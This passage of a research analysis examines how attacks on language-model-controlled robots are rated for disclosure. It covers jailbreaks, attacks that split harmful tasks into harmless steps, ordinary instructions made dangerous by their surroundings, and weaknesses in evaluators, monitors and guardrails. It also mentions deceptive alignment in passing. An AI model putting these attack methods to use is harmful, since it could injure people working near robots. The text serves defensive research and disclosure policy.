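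The difficulty of gaining physical access to a robot depends on where it works. An arm in a locked factory cell is hard to reach, and an attacker in the room also risks being seen. A robot in a shopping centre or hospital is much easier to reach because visitors are supposed to talk to it. Requiring physical access does little to stop a hostile employee.

People outside the building can also reach some robots. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found a window-cleaning robot that accepted unauthenticated Bluetooth commands from up to about 70 metres away, and a cloud service through which an intruder could send commands to 267 robot lawnmowers. These are conventional software flaws, so they are not evidence that BadRobot's spoken attacks would work from a distance, but an intruder who can send commands directly to a robot does not need to manipulate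 its language model.

The simpler rating methods in ISO/SAE 21434 hide these differences. One of them rates an attack by its route alone: high feasibility for a network attack, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for local access and very low for physical access. Another multiplies four values from CVSS:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

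The value for a physical attack vector is 0.20, so even if everything else is as easy as possible, the result is only 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou point out that both methods rate every physical attack very low, however weak the product is. An analyst who classed speaking to a robot as physical access would give BadRobot the lowest rating in every shop and hospital.

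The attack-potential method is better for robots because the window of opportunity can vary with the workplace. However, Breier and Hou cite a study from within the car industry which found that analysts understand this factor very differently. A researcher should therefore record, along with the points, who can get near the robot, for how long, and whether it has a radio or cloud connection.

### Why expertise ratings age

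In the press example, the first attacker needed six months, but an attacker with the published tool needs a week. Common Criteria warns evaluators that vulnerability information and attack tools on the internet may substantially increase what a given attacker can do.

Blindfold shows how a tool can reduce an attacker's need for robotics knowledge, which SRDA counts as an obstacle. Before building the tool, the researchers broke harmful instructions into steps by hand. Many of these instructions got past the model but failed in the simulator because the steps did not fit the robot's surroundings. The finished tool checks for such problems automatically. When the researchers removed the checker, the share of accepted attacks that the robot controlled by GPT-4o completed fell from 78% to 42%.

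General AI assistants could have the same effect on many more attacks. Mayoral-Vilches, who also proposed RVSS, and colleagues gave an AI security agent the product names of three consumer robots and no technical documents. With a human operator guiding it, the agent found 38 vulnerabilities in a lawnmower, a window cleaner and a powered exoskeleton. They say the agent worked three to five times faster than experts and that anyone with such tools can now do work that used to take months of specialised research.

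The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The authors work mainly for the company that makes the agent, and they say their times are approximate, not controlled measurements. A separate human team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours and got similar results, so examining that robot, at least, did not take months. Many of the flaws were also basic, such as robots accepting commands from anyone.

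Above all, the operators were security researchers. Their success shows that an AI agent can help specialists find new flaws in robots, but not how much it helps a novice exploit a published one. Researchers could measure that by giving novices a published robot flaw and comparing those who have an AI assistant with those who do not, but none of the studies described here did so.

Allowing for AI help is still reasonable, because a small improvement can change a rating. If an assistant let the outsider at the press succeed without technical skill and finish within a day, the total would fall from 17 to 13, raising the feasibility from medium to high. The attacker would still have to get into the building. A researcher who is unsure how much AI helps can give both totals.

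### When to redo a rating

Failure-First recommends reassessing findings with high D-Scores after 12 months. It also recommends reassessing any finding when a new defence appears, another group publishes the same discovery, robots with the weakness become more or less common, or someone exploits the weakness in a real incident.

A year is a long time to rely on a rating of expertise, since one newly published tool can make it obsolete in a day. For product certification, the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) calls for a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more have passed between the last search and the final report. A robotics researcher could follow the same rule before notifying a vendor and again before publishing. The search should also cover research papers and code, where attacks on AI models often appear first.

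Changes to the robot can also change the rating. If a maker adds a phone app or a cloud connection, the window of opportunity may go from difficult to easy. A new AI model can raise or lower the rating. In the Blindfold simulations, closed-source models such as GPT-4o completed a larger share of the attacks they accepted than open-source models did, which the researchers attribute to greater capability. A more capable replacement might refuse more attacks but carry out the rest more competently.

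When another group publishes the same attack, the attack becomes easier to repeat, so its SRDA rating should rise. But Failure-First notes that its D-Score reproducibility rating may fall, because the other publication may already contain more detail than the researcher planned to release. Both changes make sense, so a researcher who reports "reproducibility: medium" should say whether the rating describes how difficult the attack is or how much one more publication would help an attacker.

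## Rating the defences and the chance of detection

SRDA's third rating, defensibility, depends on whether there is a known defence or mitigation, even if nobody has deployed it. Failure-First reasons that defenders can act on a disclosure if a defence exists, but that otherwise the disclosure gives attackers a new capability and defenders only a warning. On a scale from very low to high, the project rates four of its 13 attack families very low, five low, four medium and none high.

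Some of the medium ratings are based on a specific defence. For example, a controller can check an altered trajectory against the limits of the arm's movement, and sensors can detect that someone has changed the robot's surroundings. The lower ratings are less consistent. In one table, Failure-First gives a very low rating to attacks that combine harmless steps into a dangerous sequence, and a low rating to attacks that transfer between robots. A second table in the same document reverses the two ratings without explanation.

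The definition also does not account for how well a defence works, so a speed limit that prevents most injuries and a prototype that worked once in a simulator both count as known mitigations.

### Detection as a separate rating

For SRDEA's fifth rating, evaluation detectability, Failure-First defines four levels:

| Rating | Definition |
|---|---|
| High | Standard evaluators detect over 80% of attacks |
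| Medium | Standard evaluators detect 40% to 80% |
| Low | Standard evaluators detect under 40% |
| Very low | Standard evaluators judge over 40% of attacks benign |

The bottom level uses a different measure from the other three, so the levels overlap. If an evaluator detects 30% of the attacks in a family and judges 60% benign, the family fits both the low and very low levels. If it detects 50%, judges 45% benign and returns an error for the other 5%, the family fits both medium and very low. Using the detection rate for all four levels, with a cut-off such as 15% for the bottom one, would remove the overlap.

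Failure-First does not apply its own threshold consistently either. It gives a very low rating to tool-chain hijacking, in which an attacker exploits the tools a model calls, and to long-horizon goal displacement, in which a plan drifts towards harm over many steps. But its grader judged 40% of the tool-chain cases and 30% of the goal-displacement cases benign, and neither figure exceeds the 40% threshold. The tool-chain rating moves that family of attacks into the strictest disclosure tier.

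Detecting an attack and stopping it are different problems. A camera system might recognise that an arm is about to start a hydraulic press too early, but raise the alarm after the press has begun to close, too late to stop the attack. Conversely, a sensor that keeps the press open while a hand is inside can prevent an injury even if nobody recognises the instruction to start it as dangerous.

Evaluation detectability covers only evaluators that grade records of a robot's behaviour, usually in testing. A monitor that watches a working robot may have a camera and other information an evaluator lacks, so it might catch attacks the evaluator misses. A researcher should count a monitor as a defence if it can stop the robot in time.

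### The Inverse Detectability-Danger Law

Failure-First added the fifth rating because of a pattern it calls the "Inverse Detectability-Danger Law". According to Failure-First, current evaluators are least likely to detect the attack families that could do the most physical harm. The project also uses the law to argue that disclosing the most dangerous attacks does little to help defenders.

The basic argument is sound. An evaluator that reads only "Can you hand me that thing on the counter?" cannot detect that the thing is a chef's knife and that a child is asking for it. A larger language model would not solve the problem, because the information is missing from the text. But this argument applies only to text evaluators and to attacks whose danger depends on the surroundings. Showing a general relationship between danger and detectability would require evidence from many kinds of attack.

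The original evidence is 91 graded traces, each a record of an instruction and a model's response. They cover 13 families, most with 5 to 20 traces. A public summary by Failure-First cites more than 10,000 graded traces, but the technical report lists 10,294 results from standard text jailbreaks, so the robot evidence is a tiny part of the total. The 91 traces came from small language models responding to written scenarios, with no robot involved.

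A single model with 1.5 billion parameters, deepseek-r1:1.5b, graded the traces. It read each response, inferred the instruction behind it and judged whether that instruction was harmful. It was also one of the two models that Failure-First attacked in its *VLA Cross-Embodiment Vulnerability Analysis*, which covers seven of the families, so it may have graded some of its own responses.

In the most important result, the grader judged nine of 20 traces of benign-instruction attacks (45%) benign. It classed the other 11 as compliance (three), partial compliance (three), refusal (one) and "hallucination refusals" (four). The 95% confidence interval for the benign share, 25.8% to 65.8%, spans the 40% threshold for a very low rating. It also includes the benign share for seven earlier attack families, about 26%. The sample is therefore too small to show that benign-instruction attacks are harder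 to detect than those families.

The grader was also unreliable. It counted 30% of the traces in each of the four supposedly least detectable families as successful attacks, but it did the same for 30.8% of 39 harmless traces. Failure-First acknowledges that the 30% may be noise. No human systematically graded the 20 traces, so nobody knows how many of the responses were dangerous, and a detection rate can't be calculated without that number.

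According to the same report, the project also did not give the attacked models the description of the robot's surroundings, so a model that agreed to hand over "that thing" would have had no way to recognise the danger.

Even the abbreviations for the attack families change meaning between documents. VAP stands for "visual adversarial perturbation" in the report on the law but "voice-action poisoning" in SRDA, and TRA changes from "temporal reasoning" to "trajectory alteration". SRDEA lists detectability and severity ratings side by side under these abbreviations, so some rows may combine ratings of two different attacks.

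### A correlation partly built into the scale

To compare danger with detectability, Failure-First grades danger from 1 to 5:

| Grade | Kind of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | Harm in text only |
| 2 | Harm in structured output |
| 3 | Harm from a recognisably dangerous action |
| 4 | Physical harm that depends on context |
| 5 | Contextual harm from an ordinary instruction |

The upper grades reflect how well hidden the danger is and depend little on how badly someone could get hurt. For example, a robot that obeys an explicit order to stab someone would get a 3, while one that bruises someone's foot after an ordinary request to fetch a toolbox would get a 5.

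Detectability is one minus the share of traces that the grader judged benign or classed as hallucination refusals. For the benign-instruction attacks, this is 1 − 13/20, or 0.35. A text grader will judge many ordinary instructions benign, so the attacks with the top danger grade tend to get low detectability scores by definition. A negative correlation between danger and detectability could therefore appear even if every family could cause equally serious injuries.

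SRDA defines its severity ratings in terms of injury, so they offer a partial check. Detectability averages about 0.44 for the six high-severity families and 0.67 for the seven medium-severity ones, so the pattern still appears but is weaker. However, the project assigned the severity ratings after seeing grading results, and the changes in family names make the comparison uncertain.

Later versions of the law cover more families. Failure-First reports a correlation of −0.822 across 27 families, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The project also shifted the ratings up and down by one point in 50,000 simulations and found that the correlation persisted. Small random errors therefore do not explain the result, but this test can't reveal a bias that comes from how danger is defined.

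The project then found an apparent exception, a family of attacks that combine an infrastructure bypass with manipulation of the AI model. Failure-First gave the family a danger grade of 4.5 and a perfect detectability score of 1.00. Including this family weakened the overall correlation to −0.680. For robot attacks alone, the correlation weakened to −0.526, with an interval that just includes zero.

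That exception may be a mistake. The seven traces, two of them harmless controls, received three benign verdicts, two refusals, one hallucination refusal and one error. The original formula gives these verdicts a score of at most 0.60, however the error and the controls are counted. Correcting the score would make the family a weaker exception, or none at all. A correlation that changes this much because of seven traces is too fragile to support a general law.

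### The experiment nobody has run

Failure-First proposes testing its explanation by giving the grader the same 20 instructions and responses, with a description of the robot's surroundings added. If the share of benign verdicts fell from 45% to below 10%, the grader's main problem would be missing information. Otherwise, the project would conclude that the weakness is structural and that evaluators need a different design. The project calls this its highest-priority experiment but had not run it.

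A failure by this grader would not support the second conclusion, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters might have all the relevant facts and still fail to infer that water makes a grease fire worse. The experiment would need a larger model as well. It would also need harmless versions of the same scenes, because a grader that labelled every kitchen dangerous would reduce the number of benign verdicts without detecting anything.

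Failure-First tested a grader that judged the robot's actions. It rated 20 of 36 adversarial traces (56%) safe and only two dangerous. The grader was the same small model, and Failure-First attributes the poor result at least partly to its size. The result is weak evidence for the project's broader claim that no available automated evaluator can detect these attacks.

*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* provides better evidence for the underlying problem. It describes a 2025 test of 13 language models on 942 scenarios, in which the models often rejected clearly unsafe commands but had difficulty anticipating dangers that arose from the situation. This supports the concern about ordinary instructions, even if no general rule covers every attack.

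### Defences in the model and around it

A developer can try to make the model safer by retraining it with safety objectives or removing a backdoor. This adds little delay while the robot runs. But no training set covers every workplace, and a robot maker that rents a closed model over the internet may be unable to retrain it. Filters can also help, though often not enough. According to Failure-First, about 75% of Blindfold's attacks still succeeded against the best text defence, compared with 93% without it.

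Most recent research places the defence closer to the robot's movements. Liu and colleagues collected 61 defence records up to August 2026 and found that 46 covered the interface through which a model issues actions, while only eight covered user instructions. For example, SafeDec restricts the actions a model can generate, and VLSA adds safety constraints to an existing VLA. An action checker can work even after an attacker has deceived the model, but only if the dangerous action breaks one of its rules. An arm that starts a press at the wrong moment may not break any rule about speed or path.

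A context-aware guardrail also takes the robot's surroundings into account. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, RoboGuard, which works in two stages. First, a separate language model uses a map of nearby objects and places to turn general safety rules, such as "do not harm humans", into specific limits on what the robot may do there. This model does not receive the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot use them to manipulate it. Second, a program checks the planner's proposed steps against those limits and replaces any plan that breaks them.

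The team tested RoboGuard on a wheeled Jackal robot with a GPT-4o planner. Under jailbreak attacks, the share of unsafe plans the robot carried out fell from 92.3% to under 2.5%, with no loss of performance on safe plans. This result shows that a language model can use physical context well when it has it.

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the second stage always produces a plan that meets the limits, but not that the limits are right. If the map omits a worker's hand inside the press, RoboGuard may approve a plan that crushes the hand. RoboGuard also needs a plan to inspect, but many VLAs produce only movements.

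For VLAs, *SAFE* proposes a detector that uses the model's internal signals to recognise when a task is going wrong, so that the robot can stop, backtrack or ask for help. Because the detector targets failures, it is less suitable for attacks in which the robot successfully carries out a harmful command, such as when an arm is told to start the press early.

Researchers should also check whether a defence limits a robot's useful behaviour. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) presents two case studies of models that generate forceful robot movements. Safeguards reduced both harmful and helpful contact with people's bodies. Losing helpful contact would be a serious drawback for a robot that helps patients out of bed.

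Liu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring false stops, delays and success at normal tasks along with the reduction in attacks. A robot that refused every instruction would have an attack success rate of zero. If a live monitor raised false alarms as often as Failure-First's grader, it would stop about 308 of every 1,000 harmless tasks, and operators would probably switch it off.

They also recommend stating whether one attack could defeat both the robot and its monitor. Two copies of the same language model may be vulnerable to the same attack, and even two different models can fail together if they rely on the same falsified map. Large models are also too slow to check every movement, so Liu and colleagues suggest running fast geometric checks continuously and using a slower model less often to assess the meaning of the robot's behaviour.

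### Physical limits and the "no defence" ratings

Some useful defences do not require the robot to understand anything. A factory can limit an arm's force and speed, install sensors that stop it when someone comes near, or confine it to a restricted zone. Failure-First states that these measures are available with current technology. It compares them to the ground-proximity warnings in aircraft, which it credits with cutting deaths in one type of crash by over 90% despite imperfect terrain data. It describes force and speed limits as the strongest defences it compares, but rates them as partial.

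This is hard to reconcile with its SRDA ratings. The project gives benign-instruction attacks a very low defensibility rating on the grounds that "no defense exists", but SRDA's definition explicitly counts mitigations. Failure-First's reports also conflict over defences that act on a robot's movements. In the report on the law, Failure-First writes that they "do not exist", but another report lists force limits, collision detection and plan verification as examples.

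The very low ratings make more sense if they refer only to repairing the model. Failure-First takes a similar position in a later report, limiting its argument about impossible defences to systems that rely on text alone. A researcher who used the SRDA rating could still conclude that a factory manager could only wait.

Physical limits prevent only some harms. A force limit makes a blow from an arm less harmful, but a knife can cut with little force and hot tea can scald with none. A force limit would not help at the press either, because the arm only has to start the machine. A sensor inside the press would be much more useful. The rating should therefore name the harm that each measure prevents.

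The rating of a defence should also cover whether the attacker could turn it off. A speed limit in the arm's software may work well against someone who can only talk to the robot, but an intruder who controls the software might remove it. A separate safety circuit with no network connection would be harder to defeat.

### Rating the fix, the mitigation and withdrawal separately

SRDA's single rating combines three questions that a researcher can answer separately. A fix removes the weakness from the product. A mitigation leaves the weakness in place but makes harm less likely or less severe. Withdrawal means that the owner stops using the robot, at least for the dangerous task. The table applies this rule to three findings:

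| Finding | Fix | Mitigation | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary instruction makes an arm start a press early | None known | Available: a sensor keeps the press open while a hand is inside | Available: the factory takes the arm off press work |
| A hard-coded key gives attackers control via Bluetooth | Available: the maker removes the key in an update | Partial: the owner keeps the robot away from public areas | Available: the owner switches the robot off |
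| A care robot obeys "help me sit up" from a patient who has just had spinal surgery | None known | Partial: a nurse approves each lift | Available, but the patient loses the robot's help |

SRDA would give the press and the care robot the same very low rating, because both findings are benign-instruction attacks. The separate ratings show that the factory has a good mitigation and the hospital has only a partial one.

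Withdrawing the robot from use needs its own column because it is almost always possible, and counting it as an ordinary mitigation would make nearly every attack look as if it had a defence. It should still be listed, since an owner might not otherwise realise that stopping is an option. How disruptive this is varies widely. A factory may be able to return press work to a person for a month, whereas a hospital that has reduced its staff may have nobody to lift patients.

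For each available measure, the researcher should record who can apply it, how long that would take and how well it has worked in tests. RoboGuard's entry, for example, would list the Jackal robot and GPT-4o planner used in its tests, and the lack of evidence for VLAs. A maker of a different robot could then judge whether the result is relevant.

The detection rating needs similar detail. "Very low" is much less informative than "a text-only grader with 1.5 billion parameters judged 9 of 20 traces benign, without seeing the surroundings". From the fuller version, an evaluator can see that the next test should use a stronger grader, describe the scene and include harmless cases for comparison.

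## Judging whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

SRDA's fourth rating, asymmetry, records whether disclosing a finding would help attackers or defenders more. Failure-First calls this the crux of the decision and offers four values: attacker-favoured, defender-favoured, neutral and mixed. The rating depends on the technique's novelty. Disclosure favours defenders if the technique would be obvious to any competent attacker but defenders have not yet understood it. If no attacker has thought of it, disclosure favours attackers because it creates a new capability.

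Failure-First rates five of its 13 attack families defender-favoured, two attacker-favoured, three neutral and three mixed. Some ratings do not follow from the criterion. The project writes that any robotics engineer would identify benign-instruction attacks after ten minutes' thought, which should make them defender-favoured, but it rates them neutral. It treats deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in tests and badly in use, as non-obvious, but rates it defender-favoured because the information helps people who design evaluations. The project seems to have considered what each side could do with the information as well as who already had it.

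By answering four smaller questions, a rater could judge more consistently whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders. Do attackers already know about the attack? If not, would they soon find it without the disclosure? Can defenders act on a warning? How quickly would each side use the information?

### When secrecy works

Computer security experts say there is "no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, set out to explain how both could be good advice. He rated the help to attackers and the help to defenders separately, which gives four cases:

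| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

SRDA does not explain how "neutral" differs from "mixed", but Swire's table suggests a distinction. A neutral finding would teach neither side much, while a mixed one would teach both sides a lot, which gives the researcher a reason to tell defenders privately. Failure-First's neutral rating for attacks that combine harmless steps fits this reading, because Blindfold had already made a similar method public. Its neutral rating for benign-instruction attacks does not fit, because Failure-First considers it essential to publish the pattern.

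Swire argues that secrecy works best against an attacker's first attempt. It works poorly for mass-market software, because attackers can easily probe the product and learn from each failure. Either situation can apply to robots. Anyone who buys a household robot can experiment on it at home, so hiding how its model fails gives little protection. An outsider who gets into a factory may have only one chance to tamper with a hydraulic press before someone notices, so the factory gains more by keeping the press's timing secret. Even then, the attacker could practise on another robot that runs the same model. According to a review of Swire's draft on the Shostack + Friends Blog, it is harder than he suggests to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt.

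### Why AI research may differ from software flaws

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, note that both OpenAI and its critics borrowed their arguments from software security. They argue that software flaws are unusually well suited to disclosure because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

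Physical systems are often harder to repair than software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He said no simple countermeasure was completely effective short of replacing the master-key system, which owners would have had to do building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where researchers normally publish such findings.

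A robot's maker may be able to update its software remotely, but someone has to visit each factory to fit a sensor to a press.

Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to use a publication but could not have made the discovery themselves. In the earlier press example, publication matters most to the follower with some technical skill, because an expert with six months to spare may not need the paper and a layman may not be able to use it. Releasing the tool with the paper extends the zone to less skilled attackers.

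The two authors tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This conclusion applies only partly to attacks on robots, because the authors' main concern was people using AI to attack others, for example by faking a chief executive's voice on the telephone. That attack exploits the habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no company can patch. But a robot has a maker and an owner who can change it or switch it off.

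They also reject the common excuse that publishing a result is fine because another group will soon publish it. If every group reasoned this way, none would hold anything back. They suggest researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A rater who follows this advice would count the chance that attackers will discover the attack, but not the chance that other researchers will publish it.

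### Rescorla's case against disclosure

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, turned the decision into a calculation. Suppose a researcher is the first person to find a flaw in a popular program. If the researcher discloses it, attackers learn about it and do some damage before everyone has installed the fix. Call this public damage. If the researcher says nothing and nobody else finds the flaw, there is no damage. If an attacker does find it, users suffer secret damage until someone notices, and then the public damage as well. With p as the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, disclosure reduces the expected damage only if:

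p × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage

If the two kinds of damage are equal, p has to be above 50%. If secret exploitation would do only a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, p has to be above 80%.

Rescorla estimated p from a public database of vulnerabilities, assuming that people find flaws in random order. If researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws, they should find fewer in a program as it ages. He found only weak signs of such a decline. The data were consistent with a constant rate of discovery, which would imply a supply so large that anyone else's chance of finding a particular flaw is close to zero.

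Rescorla also considered the opposite extreme, in which attackers eventually find every flaw. Even then, keeping a flaw secret postpones the damage, and economists usually treat a later loss as smaller than an immediate one. At a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure was worthwhile only if a flaw would do at least 12% more damage when discovered by an attacker than when disclosed by a researcher. He concluded that the evidence did not show enough benefit to justify the effort people were putting into finding flaws, though he did not claim to have proved disclosure harmful.

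The assumption that flaws are discovered in random order is questionable. In a 2004 mailing-list discussion, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were often ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. Ozment (2005) then found that people often rediscovered flaws within a short time. He took this as support for vulnerability hunting, but called the result inconclusive.

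Rescorla's model also assumes that a fix is released with the disclosure. A structural weakness in a robot's AI model has no fix, so the public damage could continue for years. Publishing a full working attack therefore looks worse than it does for software. A warning without operational detail may look much better, because it should cause less public damage. Rescorla cites research in which intrusions stayed relatively low while attackers had only a description of a flaw, then rose dramatically once tools became available.

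### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 measured rediscovery directly and seemed to disagree. The RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined 207 exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) belonging to a private group of exploit developers. The data covered 2002 to 2016, and by the end about 40% of the vulnerabilities had become public.

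To get a yearly rate, Ablon and Bogart imagined an owner who checks a stockpile of vulnerabilities once a year and throws out any that have become public. The owner would throw out 5.76% in the median year. With a check every 90 days, the median was 0.87% per check.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two parties independently found the same vulnerability in products such as the Chrome browser and the Android phone system. In July 2017 they reported that this happened to 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year, based on more than 4,300 cases (*Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, Lawfare). In October they revised the overall rate to 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

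The dispute mattered because governments keep some vulnerabilities secret for spying. The higher the rediscovery rate, the more likely it is that rivals will find a secret flaw or already have it. In their July version, Herr and colleagues estimated that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government could account for up to a third of the previously unknown vulnerabilities that people detect in use each year. This figure depends on an estimate of how many flaws the National Security Agency holds, because the actual number is secret.

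A closer look at the RAND data resolves much of the disagreement. For 127 exploits with known dates, Ablon and Bogart also calculated how long the vulnerabilities stayed out of public view. A quarter had become public within 1.51 years, or about 17% a year. The average lifetime was 6.9 years, or about 13.5% a year if the risk is constant. Both rates are well within the range Herr and colleagues reported.

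The 5.76% is probably lower for two reasons. The stockpile included exploits whose status was unknown, and these never counted as discovered. A median also gives little weight to a year in which many vulnerabilities became public at once. With 30-day checks, the median fell to zero, even though people were finding some of the flaws.

The studies also looked at different people. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws from public bug hunters and use different techniques, which would reduce the overlap in what they find. Several academic groups attacking the same few robot models are more like public bug hunters, so the higher rates are probably a better guide for them. But both studies cover conventional software, and neither directly measures how often people rediscover attacks on AI models.

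Rediscovery rates can also understate or overstate the risk from attackers. The RAND study counted a vulnerability as discovered only when it became public, so it would have missed a second attacker who kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a similar point and adds that the data set is small and possibly unusual. The rates can overstate the risk because many of the people who rediscover a flaw are researchers who mean no harm.

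Both data sets also predate AI agents that can search for vulnerabilities, like the one that examined three consumer robots. Its developers did not measure rediscovery, but people who give the same AI model the same robot software may well find some of the same flaws. It is therefore safer to treat the 2017 rates as too low for any flaw an AI agent could find.

### What an embargo risks

A researcher who delays publication is betting that nobody else will find the attack in the meantime. If the yearly rate of rediscovery is r and the risk is constant, the chance that someone finds it within m months is:

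1 − (1 − r)^(m/12)

| Yearly rate | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8%, from RAND's stockpile calculation | 1.5% | 5.8% | 11% |
| 13.5%, from RAND's average lifetime | 3.6% | 13.5% | 25% |
| 20%, from the top of Herr and colleagues' July range | 5.4% | 20% | 36% |

A three-month embargo looks safe in every row, but a two-year embargo could be anywhere from fairly safe to quite risky. The risk also grows with the number of attacks withheld. If a project withholds ten unrelated attacks for a year, the chance that someone else finds at least one is 45% at the lowest rate and 89% at the highest.

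The table probably understates the risk of short embargoes. According to Lawfare, other people had found 13.9% of the Android vulnerabilities within 60 days and 19% within 90 days. In the revised study, more than 60% of all rediscovery in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the original disclosure. This may be because several people start using a new tool or idea at about the same time. A robotics researcher who has just found an attack with a newly released AI model should expect others to find it soon. If several months pass without a rediscovery, the monthly risk has probably fallen, at least until the next tool comes out.

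Under Rescorla's formula, a rediscovery rate of 20% means that publishing the full attack reduces the expected damage only if secret exploitation would do more than four times as much damage as public exploitation. At 5.8%, it would have to do more than 16 times as much. Few attacks are likely to meet either condition, even though the calculation assumes, which favors publication, that everyone who rediscovers the attack is hostile. Independent discovery is therefore a fairly weak reason to publish working attacks quickly. It is a better reason to publish a warning, which gives attackers less to work with.

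### How fast each side can use the information

The private developers in the RAND study took a median of 22 days to produce a working exploit after finding a vulnerability. They finished 71% of the exploits within a month, and only 10% took more than 90 days. They were specialists who could reuse parts of earlier work, so a newcomer would probably be slower.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) reports that full disclosure of vulnerabilities made attacks spread faster and reach more of the targets, and that it raised the risk of a first attack. The paper compared attacks on vulnerabilities that researchers had disclosed in full with attacks on those they had disclosed in a limited way.

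Defenders are often slow to apply fixes. According to Rescorla, substantial numbers of computers are still vulnerable months after a disclosure. A factory that has to order a sensor and stop production to install it could take just as long.

The time an attacker needs varies much more between robot attacks. For a hard-coded Bluetooth key, 22 days may be a reasonable guess. A benign-instruction attack needs no code, so someone who already works beside the press could use it the day they read about it. The rater should estimate how long a first attack would take, and then how quickly attacks could spread to other robots.

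### The disclosure paradox

Failure-First argues that the attacks people most need to hear about are also the ones whose disclosure helps defenders least. It calls this the disclosure paradox. In a later report, Failure-First writes D(a) for the benefit to defenders of disclosing attack a, and A(a) for the benefit to attackers. Standard practice justifies disclosure when:

D(a) > A(a)

According to the project, current methods cannot detect or prevent the most dangerous attacks, so D(a) approaches zero for them. A(a) stays above zero because attackers gain a tested technique. The data linking danger to poor detection are weak, but even without a general link, the argument would hold for any single dangerous attack that defenders could do nothing about.

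Failure-First concludes that the asymmetry rating for such attacks should shift towards favoring attackers, no matter how obvious the attack is. But the revised table in the same report still lists benign-instruction attacks as neutral.

Failure-First considers publishing only the pattern, publishing attack scenarios together with a proposed way to detect them, or publishing the pattern at once and the scenarios after 12 to 24 months. It recommends releasing the scenarios with a detection method, arguing that this would direct effort towards better evaluation. The later report, however, describes the same recommendation as publishing the pattern and withholding the attack constructions, so a researcher could cite Failure-First in support of either choice.

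### Whether defenders really cannot act

D(a) is close to zero only if "defenders" means the people who repair or evaluate AI models. Factory owners can use the physical measures described earlier. Failure-First recommends those measures in the same report that formalises the paradox.

Buyers and regulators can act too. Failure-First suggests that an organisation using a robot ask its safety evaluator whether the tests cover dangers from the surroundings or only dangerous wording. It also recommends that regulators require evaluators to state what their tests leave out. A buyer could ask the same question before signing a contract. People need to know that such attacks exist before they can ask about them, so a warning has some value even when it leads to no technical defence.

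The value of disclosing an attack depends on how many people act on the warning. As an invented example, suppose a published warning doubles the number of attacks on workers at presses. If 60% of factories respond by fitting a sensor that prevents 90% of the injuries, total injuries fall by 8%. If only 40% do, injuries rise by 28%. The same warning can therefore help or harm, depending on how well it reaches factory owners.

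The paradox also leaves out accidents. A press operator can mistakenly give an ordinary instruction at the wrong moment and cause the same injury as an attacker would on purpose. A sensor in the press prevents both kinds of injury. Failure-First itself estimates that unintentional harm from robots is about 60 times as great as harm from attacks, assuming that 10% of attacks succeed. The estimate depends on assumed inputs, so the true ratio could be very different. If the estimate is roughly right, a warning that doubled the harm from attacks would still reduce total harm as long as it prevented about 2% of accidental harm.

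This objection to the paradox is strong for benign-instruction attacks, Failure-First's main example. The paradox is more persuasive where owners have few good options, as with the hospital's care robot, or may never hear the warning, as with a household robot. In those cases, a detailed publication could easily help attackers more than defenders.

### The case for openness

Some researchers think that withholding safety findings, even temporarily, does more harm than good. Failure-First presents their reasoning as a serious argument. They argue that companies will continue to build more capable robots whether or not safety researchers publish. In their view, motivated attackers can find whatever a researcher can find, so delay mainly keeps defenders ignorant. They also argue that a small team working in private cannot build defences as well as a whole research community can.

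The point about companies is true, but it shows only that the danger will grow even without publication, not that a particular publication would reduce it. The point about the research community is stronger, since the people who could build a physical-safety monitor may work in a different field from those who found the attack. But a researcher can get part of this benefit by sharing details with selected defenders, as in Swire's information-sharing case.

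Failure-First accepts the argument that attackers would discover obvious attacks independently, such as those that use benign instructions or combine harmless steps. It finds the argument weaker for plans that drift towards harm over many steps, because an attacker would need to understand how a particular model plans. It also finds the argument weaker for attacks that transfer between robots, because few attackers would test for transfer systematically.

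The distinction is sensible, but the second example is doubtful. An attacker with a prompt that works on one robot would naturally try it on another, without any systematic testing. A researcher might therefore publish the idea that attacks transfer, but be more careful with a list of which attacks transfer to which robots, since that information is not obvious.

Researchers also have trouble judging whether their own discovery is obvious, since almost anything can seem obvious once explained. One inexpensive check would be to give a few robotics engineers a description of the robot, without the finding, and ask them to list ways to make it dangerous. If most of them come up with the attack in an afternoon, secrecy is unlikely to keep it from attackers for long.

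Applying the four questions to three newly found weaknesses gives different ratings for different kinds of disclosure:

| | Hard-coded Bluetooth key | Ordinary instruction at a press | Plan that drifts towards harm |
|---|---|---|---|
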